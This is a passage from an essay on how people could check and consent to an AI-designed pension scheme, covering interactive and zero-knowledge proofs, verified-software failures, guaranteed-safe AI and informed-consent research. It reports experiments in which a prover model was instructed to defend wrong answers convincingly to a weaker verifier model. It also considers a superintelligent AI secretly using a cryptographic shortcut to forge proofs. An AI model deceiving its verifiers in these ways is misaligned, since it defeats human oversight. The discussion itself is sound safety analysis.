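The bounds conflict, since every extra check is another chance for a true claim to fail. If there are 100 requirements, and the organiser accepts a 5% risk of being convinced by a false claim and carries out 90% of her checks correctly, she needs more than 300 passes. But 0.9^300 is about 2 in 100 trillion, so the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes every check is negligible. A good schedule might do much better in practice, because a slip need not make a check fail, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

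A well-designed check helps more than a longer review. To verify that one table of numbers is the product of two others, a person could multiply them out, which finds any error if she makes no mistakes. She could instead multiply both sides of the claimed equation by the same random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. This takes much less work and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Using assumed rates of human error as an illustration, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the full multiplication could let a wrong answer through 6.2% of the time. Five of the smaller checks reduce this to 3.3% and still accept a correct answer at least 91% of the time.

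The assumption about human reliability becomes more doubtful as the prover becomes more capable. The value of *c* must hold even against a model that gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse the person checking them. An average success rate from ordinary users wouldn't establish that. The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If an AI may keep submitting new false claims, each with a 5% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of twenty is accepted is 64%.

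Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model played the verifier. No humans took part, and the verifier followed no prescribed checks or evidence threshold, so the simulations don't test the two bounds. The prover answered difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and the verifier challenged its reasoning. Most of the runs came from the earlier *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which Sedoc, Zhang and Foster say that formal soundness and completeness don't carry over to such models. The table shows how often the verifier accepted an initial answer that the prover never changed.

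| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

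In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, and Haiku accepted it in 12 of 198 runs. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two Claude models that did well on GPQA Diamond did badly on the harder questions, where Haiku's acceptance was no sign that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood. A member questioning a superintelligent designer about its rules would lack that knowledge from the start. She would need checks like the one with the coin and the two balls, which works even when the verifier knows nothing about the subject.

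### When the claim depends on human judgement

All these methods need someone to write the claim as a computation. Whether a scheme treats people fairly depends on what people would judge to be fair, and nobody can write that as a computation. Theorists can still represent human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect.

Suppose the scheme makes 10,000 decisions a year about hardship payments. The AI claims that a panel of members would approve enough of them for the scheme to pass a fairness review. The panel could judge all 10,000 decisions, but members would like a method that needs only a few dozen judgements.

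No such method can work for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* for an oracle that gives random answers, where knowing some answers reveals nothing about the rest. Two such oracles can agree everywhere except at one random place. If a computation consults the oracle 10,000 times, its result may depend on that one answer, and a verifier who checks a few dozen answers will almost certainly miss it. For some computations, the number of questions the verifier must ask therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of times the computation consults the oracle. This holds even if the proof allows many rounds of interaction and a dishonest prover is assumed to have limited computing power.

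One response is to add a second prover and let two AI systems argue against each other in front of the verifier. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that this assumes the two systems are equally able and one is truthful. They show that a single prover is enough under either of two conditions.

One condition is that the computation is robust, meaning that its result would stay the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers changed. Suppose the fairness review can tolerate errors in 5% of the judgements. In a simplified version of the method, the AI commits to a list of all 10,000 judgements and proves that they lead to a pass. The verifier then asks the panel to judge 60 of the decisions, chosen at random. If more than 5% of the listed judgements are wrong, this check will expose at least one of them about 95% of the time. If 5% or fewer are wrong, the result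 is still correct.

The other condition is that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. A false list of answers then differs from the true one almost everywhere, as in the table of a million places, so the verifier needs to ask the oracle only one question. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but there is little reason to expect human judgement to follow one.

Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume robustness where human judgement is concerned, because people make mistakes and a result that changes with a few of their answers doesn't mean much. This assumption is reasonable for the claim that members would approve of at least 90% of the hardship decisions, if the true figure is well above 90%. But the claim that members would approve of every decision is false if they would disapprove of even one. A single exception also falsifies the catch-all promise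 that the scheme does nothing its members would object to if told. Spot checks of human judgement therefore cannot give people some of the assurances they would most like to have.

Even under these conditions, the verifier needs a description of the computation that the prover claims to have carried out. When nobody knows how to perform a task, such as designing a pension scheme that a million people will be glad to have joined, the verifier has no such description. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do in that case.

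### Proofs that assume a limited prover

Some systems are sound only if the prover can't solve certain very hard mathematical problems. Cryptographers call these arguments, and keep the word "proof" for systems that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues give both kinds. Their arguments need much less work from the verifier and fewer rounds of questions, so people who build practical systems often prefer arguments.

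The weakness usually lies in how the prover commits to its answers. The prover sends a short digital fingerprint of a million-entry table rather than the table itself. When the verifier asks for an entry, the prover supplies it with a little extra data that lets the verifier check it against the fingerprint. There are far more possible tables than fingerprints, so many tables share the same fingerprint. The system is secure only because nobody knows how to find two that do. A prover who could find them could change its answers after seeing the questions, and so "prove" false statements.

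This risk seems small for ordinary provers, since experts have tried for years to break the best fingerprinting methods, but nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard. A superintelligent AI would still have limited computing power, so it would fail too if the problems are hard. But if human mathematicians have missed a shortcut, such an AI is the prover most likely to find it, and it could keep the shortcut secret.

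Members could insist on a system that is sound against any prover and accept the extra work. Or they could make the AI deposit the whole table with a custodian before anyone chooses which entries to read. They would then not need a fingerprint, but they would have to trust the custodian not to let the AI alter the table.

### Conviction without understanding

The colour-blind man learns only that the balls differ in colour, not which one is red. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff called such a proof zero-knowledge, and defined it by what the verifier could have produced alone. If the woman is honest, her answers only repeat what he did after each coin toss, so he could have written out the whole exchange without her, and it can't have taught him anything beyond the truth of the claim.

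Zero-knowledge proofs also exist for much more complicated claims. In one devised by Manuel Blum, a prover claims to know a route that visits every town on a map exactly once and returns to its start. Finding such a route on a large map may be practically impossible. In each round, she copies the map with the towns' names shuffled and covers every part of the copy. The verifier then tosses a coin to decide whether she must uncover the whole copy and show how its names match the original, or uncover only the roads on her route. A prover who knows a route can do either, but one who doesn't can prepare for only one of the two requests, so she has an even chance of getting caught each time. The verifier sees either a map with no route marked or a route through towns he can't identify.

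Many claims can be turned into puzzles of this sort. An AI could use one to show that it has a rulebook in which contributions never exceed 12%, without revealing the rules. For a member who could not have understood the rulebook, the evidence for the cap is about as good as before. But hiding the rules can leave members worse protected even if the proof is sound, because nobody else, including consumer groups and rival AI systems, could examine the rules for unlisted effects.

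Mathematicians have long disputed whether one can accept a result without following the reasons for it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Part of their proof was a computer calculation too long for anyone to check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look over the whole proof and see that it works. He thought that accepting the four-colour proof meant letting something like experimental evidence into mathematics. Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that relying on a computer need not make a person's knowledge depend on experiment in this way. He compared it to relying on what another person says, which people are entitled to do, other things being equal, without collecting evidence that the speaker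 is reliable.

Burge's comparison suits a trusted computer better than a suspect AI. People lose their entitlement to take someone's word when they have reason to doubt them, and members may have many reasons to doubt the designer of their pension scheme. An interactive proof gives them evidence they can rely on even if they doubt the designer.

Random checks leave a small, known chance of error. The best-known mathematical example is the Miller–Rabin test for whether a large number is prime. It picks smaller numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. If the large number isn't prime, each calculation reveals this with probability at least 3/4, so the chance that it passes 20 rounds is less than one in a trillion.

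Mathematicians use such tests but don't count them as proofs. In a 1997 article, *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof*, Don Fallis asked what conventional proofs contribute to knowledge that these tests cannot. His main example was a test-tube experiment in which a researcher uses strands of DNA to represent the points of a network and the links between them, and mixes many copies. If some path visits every point exactly once, a strand that represents it will almost certainly form, so finding none is very strong evidence that no such path exists. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis was inclined to think that conventional proofs aren't indispensable here, and that leading journals should publish results established by such methods. Mathematicians already accept proofs that have gaps, are enormously long or rely on computers, and any of these may well contain a mistake.

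Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, distinguishes the confidence that random tests give from a person's confidence that they will lose a lottery, which is very high but doesn't feel like knowledge. A lottery ticket looks the same whether or not it has won, and its owner is confident only because winners are rare. The Miller–Rabin test, however, would very probably have come out differently if the number had not been prime. The colour-blind man's 20 rounds would also very probably have come out differently if the claim he was testing had been false, so he has better grounds for confidence than the odds alone would give him.

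### Why an onlooker may not be convinced

Easwaran thinks that mathematicians do have a reason to treat random tests differently. A conventional proof is transferable, because an expert can be convinced of the result by the steps on the page alone. A report of a Miller–Rabin test is not transferable. Up to a quarter of the smaller numbers may fail to reveal that a number isn't prime, and an author could have listed only those, so the reader has to trust that the author chose at random. Easwaran stresses that this isn't a problem for the author, who knows how she chose the numbers. It matters only because mathematics is communal, and people want to build on one another's results without taking anyone's word. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, accepts that his earlier argument left a gap here, because he had considered only the goals of individual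 mathematicians.

Jackson (2009) answers in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that readers can run the test themselves. Readers of a conventional proof also have to fill in steps, and they may fill them in differently. Similarly, an author can report that a number is prime and invite readers to confirm it with as many random trials as they need. The author passes on the method, and her own list of random numbers is only a record of the trials she ran.

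Jackson's answer works for prime numbers because anyone who knows the number can test it without help, but it doesn't work for the two balls. Suppose the colour-blind man films all 20 rounds and shows the film to his sister, who is also colour-blind. The woman in the film answers correctly every time, but the man could have told the woman beforehand when he would swap, so two people with identical red balls could have made exactly the same film. Unless his sister trusts him, she has no reason to be convinced, even though he has good reason to be. To have the same grounds as he does, she would have to toss her own coin, and the woman would have to agree to play again.

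Because the two-ball game is zero-knowledge, its record cannot convince anyone else. The man could have written the record alone, so the exchange teaches him nothing beyond the claim being proved, and the record proves nothing to others. Similarly, a pension member could question the AI for an afternoon and be rightly convinced, yet have no evidence that would convince her husband.

There are ways to convince onlookers too. If an audience watches the man toss his coin and swap the balls as it dictates, while the woman can see neither the toss nor the swap and nobody can signal to her, the audience has nearly as much reason to be convinced as he does. Similarly, if a custodian holds the table for a probabilistically checkable proof, each member can look up places chosen at random. Cryptographers can also replace the verifier's questions with numbers calculated from the prover's own earlier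 messages by a method that scrambles them unpredictably, which produces a document that anybody can check at any time. But a prover with enough computing power could try different opening messages until the calculated questions suited it, so these documents are usually sound only against provers with limited computing power. A member who suspects that the AI has the mathematical ability to forge such a document may therefore prefer to ask her own questions, though this is hardly practical for a whole population.

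### What this gives a person who is deciding whether to consent

Suppose a prospective member has asked the AI questions she chose at random and become convinced that her contributions will never exceed 12% of her income. If she understands the formal claim correctly, she can rely on the cap when deciding whether to join, whatever the AI's intentions were.

But she can't learn from further rounds of questions whether a pension is worth 12% of her income. An explanation of the design can sometimes help her decide. If she learned that her contributions rise when other members fall ill, she might think the increases fair and be glad to pay them, or she might want no part in the arrangement. The proof that contributions stay under 12% is equally convincing to a member who feels safer with a large pension and to one who would rather spend the money while her children are young.

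## Whether the proved statement is the promise people understand

A member who has questioned the AI about her contributions can be sure of a formal statement, but she will decide whether to join based on an ordinary sentence. The proof establishes a formal specification, which describes the real scheme only if the model of the world behind it is accurate and the tools that check the proof work properly. Somebody then puts the specification into an ordinary sentence, and the member interprets it. A sound proof system makes the step from proof to specification very reliable, but a mistake in any later step can leave her with a false belief about the scheme even if the proof is flawless.

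This can happen even with the 12% cap, which translates into symbols almost word for word. Suppose she earns 3,000 a month before tax and takes home 2,400. If the specification defines income as earnings before tax, the scheme can take 360 a month, which is 15% of her take-home pay. If she was thinking of take-home pay, she has misunderstood the cap, and checking the proof again wouldn't reveal the mistake.

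### Facts that stand in for a forbidden trait

Property (4) of the pension scheme is that no payment depends on listed personal traits. A natural way to specify this is:

> For any two possible members whose records differ only in the listed traits, the scheme pays both the same amount.

Suppose the list of forbidden facts includes ethnicity but not home address, and 90% of one ethnic group but only 10% of the other live in the north. If the scheme pays 900 a month in the north and 1,000 in the south, the first group gets 910 on average and the second gets 990. The specification still holds, because two neighbours who differ only in ethnicity get the same payment. Address is a proxy for ethnicity here, a permitted fact that carries much of the same information as a forbidden one.

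An AI could arrive at such a scheme without aiming to treat the groups differently. Predicting how long each member will live would help it keep costs down, and address helps with that prediction. Members could add address to the list, but the distance they travel to work or the shops they use might predict lifespan almost as well.

They could ask for equal average payments to the two groups instead. But suppose the first group earns 2,000 a month on average, the second earns 3,000, and everyone's pension is half of what they earned. The average pensions are then 1,000 and 1,500, even though people with the same earnings get the same pension. To make the averages equal while still linking pensions to earnings, the scheme would have to pay people with the same earnings different amounts according to their ethnicity, which property (4) forbids. Some members would call the first scheme fair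 and others the second. A proof can establish either property, but people have to choose beforehand which one they mean by "no discrimination".

The property also covers only payments, but a member who reads it as a general promise of equal treatment will probably assume it covers contributions and refunds too.

### The economy behind the solvency figure

Property (5) allows the scheme at most a 0.1% chance of insolvency under its economic model. Take the same 360-month model as before, in which good and bad months are equally likely and independent, and suppose the scheme runs out of money if more than 209 months are bad. In the model this happens about 0.09% of the time, so the property is true. The chance is different if the real economy behaves differently:

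| How the economy really behaves | Chance of insolvency within 30 years |
|---|---|
| As the model assumes | 0.09% |
| Each month has a 52% chance of being bad | 0.9% |
| Each month has a 55% chance of being bad | 11% |
| Half of all months are bad in the long run, but each month has an 80% chance of being like the one before | 6% |

The proof is equally valid in every row because it is about the model. The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because its model is right about how often bad months occur but leaves out their tendency to come together, as they do in a recession. Someone who checked only how often they occur would find that the model was right.

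A member can roughly allow for this. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that bad months are really 55% likely, and otherwise trusts the model, she should put the chance of insolvency at about 0.6%. Almost nine-tenths of that comes from her doubt about the model, which a better proof would not reduce.

An actuary who distrusted the model would keep extra money in reserve. But an AI looking for the cheapest scheme that satisfies property (5) has no reason to keep more than the model requires, so its scheme may be about as fragile as the property allows. A scheme with a million members might also change the economy it depends on. If a third of them moved to the districts that pay bonuses, rents and the cost of care there would probably rise, and a model built from past data would not include those increases.

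Even with a perfect model, "the scheme stays solvent" is a weaker promise than "my pension is safe". All five properties could remain true while a member's pension lost much of its value. The scheme could stay solvent through a bad decade by cutting everyone's payments to the floor, so a member who had been getting 1,400 a month might get 600. If the specification sets the floor as a fixed amount of money and prices rise by 2% a year, 600 will buy in thirty years what about 330 buys today.

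### A secret key that stayed secret

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, the two exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key, which they then use to encrypt everything else. Researchers had proved that this key stays secret, and others had proved that the encryption method is secure. For over a decade, the only known attack on the exchange was guessing passwords, until *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) presented another. An attacker could trick a device into reinstalling a key it was already using. This reset counters whose values must never repeat under the same key if the encryption is to be safe.

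The attacker didn't learn the key, so the proved property still held. But the proof didn't cover when a device installs the key or how often. People who heard that the exchange was "proved secure" presumably cared about their messages, and would have been surprised that the messages could be at risk while the key stayed secret. Two parts of the system had each been correctly proved secure, but no proof showed that they were secure together.

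Other researchers later built a formal model that allowed for repeated counter values. The attack appeared in the model without countermeasures, and they proved that the keys and the data stayed secret with certain countermeasures. Better specifications are evidently possible, but these researchers knew what the earlier model had left out because someone had already found the attack.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

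Many online services keep copies of the same data on several computers, so that the service survives if one of them fails. Keeping the copies consistent is difficult, and three research teams had written programs for the job, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, with machine-checked proofs of correctness. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in these programs and found 16.

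Eleven of the bugs concerned the layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disks, and most of these could make a server crash or hang. Verdi's server, for example, was written to expect each request in one piece and crashed if a request arrived in two. Chapar's servers were designed for a network that never lost or repeated a message, but they sent messages by a method that can do both. The proofs were valid for the network the designers had assumed. A similar fault in the pension scheme might lead it to calculate a contribution of 12% correctly but collect it twice because the instruction to the bank arrived twice.

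Another three bugs were in the tools used for verification. IronFleet's tools could report that any program had passed, even one containing a plainly false statement. This happened when the program that does the proving crashed and the tool that reads its output stopped before reaching the error message, so a developer would have seen no warning. None of the three bugs was in the parts of the tools that reason about proofs.

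The last two bugs were in specifications, and they are the most relevant to the pension scheme. One of Chapar's sample applications uploads a photo and then a post announcing it. A check was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see the post could also see the photo. By mistake, it confirmed only that anyone who could see the post could see the post, so it would have passed however badly the system behaved.

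A client that gets no reply to a request sends it again, so a server has to recognise repeats and carry out each request only once. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. When they reported this, the developers answered that they already knew, and that "linearizability", the technical term for what they had proved, didn't include carrying out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues thought most users would expect it to. Pension members can certainly disagree about what "solvent" means if specialists can disagree about such a carefully defined term.

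### What verification did prevent

The same study is also good evidence for proofs. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for mistakes in how the three programs carried out their central procedures for keeping the copies consistent, and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four mature, unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs sampled, 12 were in the corresponding procedures, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users, but they offer a plausible explanation for the difference. One mistake by its programmers is enough to make an ordinary program fail, while a verified component lacks a proved property only if the program has a mistake and the specification or the tools have a matching mistake that hides it.

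The CompCert compiler provides even stronger evidence. Its developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program should. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested 11 compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs, only 11 of them in CompCert. Six of those 11 made it silently produce wrong code, and all six were in an unverified part of CompCert. Two more arose because the formal model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, but another program in the chain caught the faulty instructions.

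CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to some of the unverified code. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the testers had found no program that the new version translated wrongly. They had found such programs for every other compiler in the study. They also found bugs in the stage that rearranges a program to make it faster in every compiler except CompCert. CompCert's guarantee still depends on a good deal of unproved software, and people have since found other bugs, including some that could silently produce wrong code.

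In both studies the failures were mostly at the edges of the proofs, where they meet the network, the processor or human expectations. This is encouraging for members of the pension scheme, because they can examine those edges without understanding the rules in between. One method, suggested by Fonseca and colleagues, is to break a program deliberately and check whether it still passes verification. Their tool made random changes to IronFleet until it had disabled the handling of repeated requests and the program still passed verification. This took an average of between 18 and about 8,000 attempts, depending on where in the program the tool started.

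A consumer group could do something similar with the pension scheme. Without having to understand the rulebook, it could add a rule to the end, such as "pay 100 less to anyone who lives in the north", and ask for a new proof of property (4). If the proof succeeded, members would learn that property (4) does not protect them from this kind of rule. Fonseca and colleagues would prefer such tests to come from people who did not write the specification, and the same precaution makes sense here. But the group would test only for rules it had thought of.

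### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use the same approach for AI systems that act in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of methods with three components. A world model describes how the AI's environment behaves and responds to the AI's actions. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

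The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it needn't describe everything. Where possible, it should also allow for more possibilities than could really occur, to be safe. For property (5), this might mean replacing the 50% chance of a bad month with a range from 45% to 55% and requiring the scheme to pass at every value. The scheme would then need enough money to survive 227 bad months instead of 209, which would mean lower pensions or higher contributions for members. If the range were wide enough to include an economy in which nearly every month is bad, no scheme would pass.

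Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the model and the world. Their proposal has the advantage of putting the assumptions in writing, where rivals can challenge them, whereas an AI that simply declared the scheme safe would leave them hidden. But the hardest part is building the world model, which no proof can validate. Economists can test a model of the economy against the past, but they can't prove that the next thirty years will resemble the past. A world model for a pension scheme would also have to include people, who move house, fall ill, vote and change their minds about what they want.

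Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, concedes that stating each field's models and safety rules precisely will take enormous effort. He expects AI systems to do much of this by translating manuals and textbooks into formal language. The formal version tends to be 4 to 10 times as long as the original, so a 300-page manual might become 1,200 to 3,000 pages. He also mentions a proof checker for one formal language that is only 708 lines long. A programmer could read the checker in a day or so, but the members would have to rely on the judgement of a person or another AI that the thousands of pages describe the real world.

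Reusing specifications would help. Omohundro suggests that standards bodies could write them once for many uses, and Fonseca and colleagues also regard reuse as a good way to gain confidence in a specification. If every pension scheme in a country used the same definition of income, people would notice the confusion between pay before and after tax fairly quickly. But a truly novel scheme designed by an AI would also need new specifications, and nobody would have had years to find the mistakes in them.

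Later projects have mostly chosen problems that need only a small world model. Philipp's AI agents prove things about computer programs, and Gabbay's certificates cover single actions such as approving an invoice. An AI that designs institutions could not restrict itself this way, because its most important effects would be on how people live.

### Mathematics that a computer has checked

Mathematical proofs don't depend on a world model, so they show which difficulties remain when none is needed. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an AI model's attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had announced ten AI-generated results, each solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing open problem.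 According to the company's account, as quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts with the help of the same model, which then translated each argument into Lean, partly addressing the difficulty of verification.

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. If the program accepts a proof, a mathematician doesn't need to search it for gaps. But she still has to check that the Lean statement is the theorem stated in the manuscript and that each definition has its usual meaning. In a result about packing spheres, a definition that accidentally allowed the spheres to overlap would make the theorem worthless. She should also check that the proof introduces no extra assumptions, which is fairly easy because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

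In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose somebody used natural numbers to specify that the total paid to a member minus the total charged to her is never less than zero. The statement would be true of any scheme, including one that charged her 500 a month and never paid her anything, and Lean would accept the proof. Someone who knew the convention would spot the mistake immediately, but most members would read the formula as a guarantee that they could not lose money.

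The same AI model wrote the original arguments and the Lean versions. That doesn't matter for the steps of the proofs, but it does for the statements and definitions, because a model that misunderstood a problem might repeat the misunderstanding in both versions. Mathematicians have some protection, since other people stated the open problems long before the model attempted them, and specialists can compare the Lean statements with the published ones. Nobody has published a statement of what a pension scheme ought to guarantee its members. If the AI writes both the specification and the proof, the members can compare the specification only with the ordinary sentence, which the AI may also have written.

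### How much people understand of what they agree to

Suppose that experts have examined the specification and the sentence describes it well. The member still has to understand the sentence. Medical research offers the best evidence on how often people do. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies of people who had been asked to join clinical trials, or of their parents or guardians. The table gives some of the pooled results:

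| Fact about the trial | Share who understood it |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Its possible benefits | 74.0% |
| Its purpose | 69.6% |
| Its risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Whether other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| What a placebo was | 53.3% |
| Randomization, meaning that chance decides who gets which treatment | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% could name at least one risk. The studies varied widely in size and results, so these figures are rough. For randomization, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 63%. Tam and colleagues found no improvement over thirty years, although researchers had tried many ways to improve the consent process. A later review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), also describes patients' understanding of the basic components of consent as limited.

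The figures may even be too high. People did better on several points when they chose from a set of answers than when they answered in their own words, and Tam and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions overstate understanding. This matters for any operator that asks members to tick a box beside each property. But some of the studies questioned people months or years after they had agreed, and the ability to name a risk declined with time, so some participants may have understood when they signed and then forgotten.

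Roughly a quarter of participants didn't understand that "You can leave at any time" applied to them, although it is about as short and simple as a property can be. Property (3) of the pension scheme is very similar but adds a 60-day period and a refund. If a member had a 75% chance of understanding each of the five properties, independently of the others, only 24% of members would understand all five. The true figure would probably be higher, since someone who understands one property is more likely to understand the rest, but it would still be well below 100%.

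Some participants may have understood the statement that they could refuse or withdraw but not believed it. Tam and colleagues found that fewer people in low-income countries understood that they were free to do either, and suggest that some may not have dared to for fear of their doctor's disapproval. A formal proof that the scheme's rules allow members to leave would be of little use to a member who expected her employer to punish her for leaving.

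### Whether a short list is easier to understand than a design

These figures give some support to property consent. The two facts people understood least, randomization and placebos, concern how a trial works, while risks, benefits and the right to leave concern what may happen to the participant. If this pattern is general, a list of properties should be easier to understand than even a good explanation of a design. However, the estimates overlap a good deal, and the pattern may have more to do with familiarity than with design. Most people have left a job or a club, but few have had a treatment chosen for them at random. Property (5), which involves a probability under an economic model, may be no easier to understand than randomization.

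Length probably matters too. Tam and colleagues cite an analysis of attempts to improve understanding, in which better consent forms and longer discussions helped but multimedia presentations did not. With a list of five sentences, a member could spend ten minutes discussing each property and finish within an hour, whereas a full account of even an ordinary pension scheme might take all day.

A sentence that is easy to read can still be easy to misunderstand. Participants who don't know what randomization is may at least realise that they don't know. But a member who reads "Contributions never exceed 12% of a member's income" and takes "income" to mean her take-home pay has no reason to ask what it means. She would find a "certified fair" label even easier to read, but would learn even less from it about which kind of unequal payment the certifier had ruled out. If an experiment found that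 people trust a scheme more when it carries such a label, that would not show that they know what the certifier checked.

The pooled medical studies can't settle this question, because Tam and colleagues left out studies that compared different methods of obtaining consent, and none of the participants were weighing up formal proofs. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take an ordinary pension scheme and divide volunteers at random into four groups, which would receive the five properties, an explanation of the design, both, or only a certification label. They would then ask each volunteer how much the scheme could take from someone who earns 3,000 before tax, whether two people with the same earnings could get different pensions, and what would happen to payments in a ten-year recession. They should also ask how confident each volunteer was, because a short list might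 make people more confident without making their answers more accurate.

Nobody seems to have run this test. It would also have to use a scheme that people can explain, so that the second group could be given an explanation. For a scheme that no human can understand, researchers could only compare different wordings of the list. An operator could do that before asking anyone to join, by trying each sentence on a few hundred people and rewriting it until most of them answered questions about particular cases correctly. If a third of them still thought the cap applied to take-home pay, the operator could change the sentence or, better, ask the AI to prove the cap people had expected.

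## Guarantees that one can withdraw

Careful wording won't stop some members from misreading an operator's promises, or alert them to effects that nobody listed. One could reply that this matters much less if members can leave. Someone who eats at a restaurant without seeing the kitchen risks little, because she need not go back. Likewise, if property (3) of the pension scheme lets members withdraw, perhaps they can join without understanding its design, try it, and leave if they don't like it.

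### Why withdrawal matters to consent

O'Neill thinks we ask for consent to make sure that nobody deceives or coerces the person who gives it. The layers of information she recommends guard patients against deception, and an easy way to rescind consent lets them check that nobody is coercing them. She admits that this has limits, since a surgeon can't put an appendix back and a patient who refuses surgery has to go without it.

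Members of the pension scheme can ask for more properties but never for an explanation of the design, so they depend more on being able to withdraw. That option turns one decision about thirty years into many smaller ones, each made with more experience of what the scheme does. Withdrawing also ends the operator's permission, so the woman who hears about the resettlement bonuses in her twelfth year could stop the deductions without having to show that anyone should have told her sooner.

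Some bioethicists suspect that people cannot give up the right to withdraw even if they want to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is fairly easy to accept a patient's request that her doctors decide for her, as long as she can take back control. But she may be unable to waive the right to revoke her consent to a bodily intrusion, or the right not to enter a clinical trial that she can't leave. The encyclopedia offers these only as possibilities, and a deduction from wages doesn't intrude on the body as surgery does. It quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who points out that he could move out of a house he disliked but "cannot move from [his] body".

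John Stuart Mill makes a more general argument in *On Liberty* (1859), where he defends the courts' refusal to enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. Society normally leaves people's choices alone because a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least endurable. A slave has given up all his later choices, so his staying is not evidence that he finds slavery endurable. By the same reasoning, the fact that members stay in a pension scheme is some evidence that it suits them, but only if they are free to leave.

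Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the slavery contract. *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism* (Pérez Salazar, 2021) describes C. L. Ten's reading, on which people may make mistakes but may not give up the chance to correct them. Ten thinks the contract would be much less unusual if the slave could reclaim his freedom at set intervals. Dworkin, whom Sneddon quotes, likewise wants to preserve a person's liberty to make future choices. On these readings, an exit every few years might be enough. But Pérez Salazar also cites an 1871 letter in which Mill wanted to criminalize entering into contracts that bound Chinese migrants to particular employers. Those contracts ran for a fixed term, so Mill can't have objected only to permanence.

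Others would allow much more. *A liberal argument for slavery* (2003) defends the view that people can waive the right not to be enslaved. *Voluntary Slavery* rejects lifelong slavery contracts because people are fallible, but would have courts enforce fixed-term ones.

A pension is very far from slavery, and Mill might have let it bind its members. He doubted that any contract should be wholly irrevocable, except contracts about money. That exception covers a scheme that only collects contributions and pays pensions, but it is harder to classify one that also leads a third of its members to move house.

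### Three things a guarantee of exit might mean

Under property (3), any member can leave within 60 days with a stated refund. This could mean within 60 days of joining, which would not help the woman in her twelfth year. It could also mean that the operator must release her within 60 days of any request to leave. Suppose the AI has proved the second version.

#### A formal right to leave

She then has a formal right to leave. The proof depends only on the rules, as with the 12% cap, and it excludes some real dangers, such as an obscure clause that lets the operator refuse her request.

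But a guarantee that any member can leave doesn't mean that all the members can leave at once. Suppose the average refund is 15,000 and the scheme can quickly sell 9 billion of its investments. If all million members leave together, it can pay 600,000 of them, and the other 400,000 have to wait. News of a shocking unlisted effect would make people want to leave at once, and anyone who foresaw the queue would have reason to leave at the first rumour. The AI could design a scheme that can refund everybody at once, but the scheme would have to hold investments that are easy to sell, which usually earn less.

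#### A practicable exit

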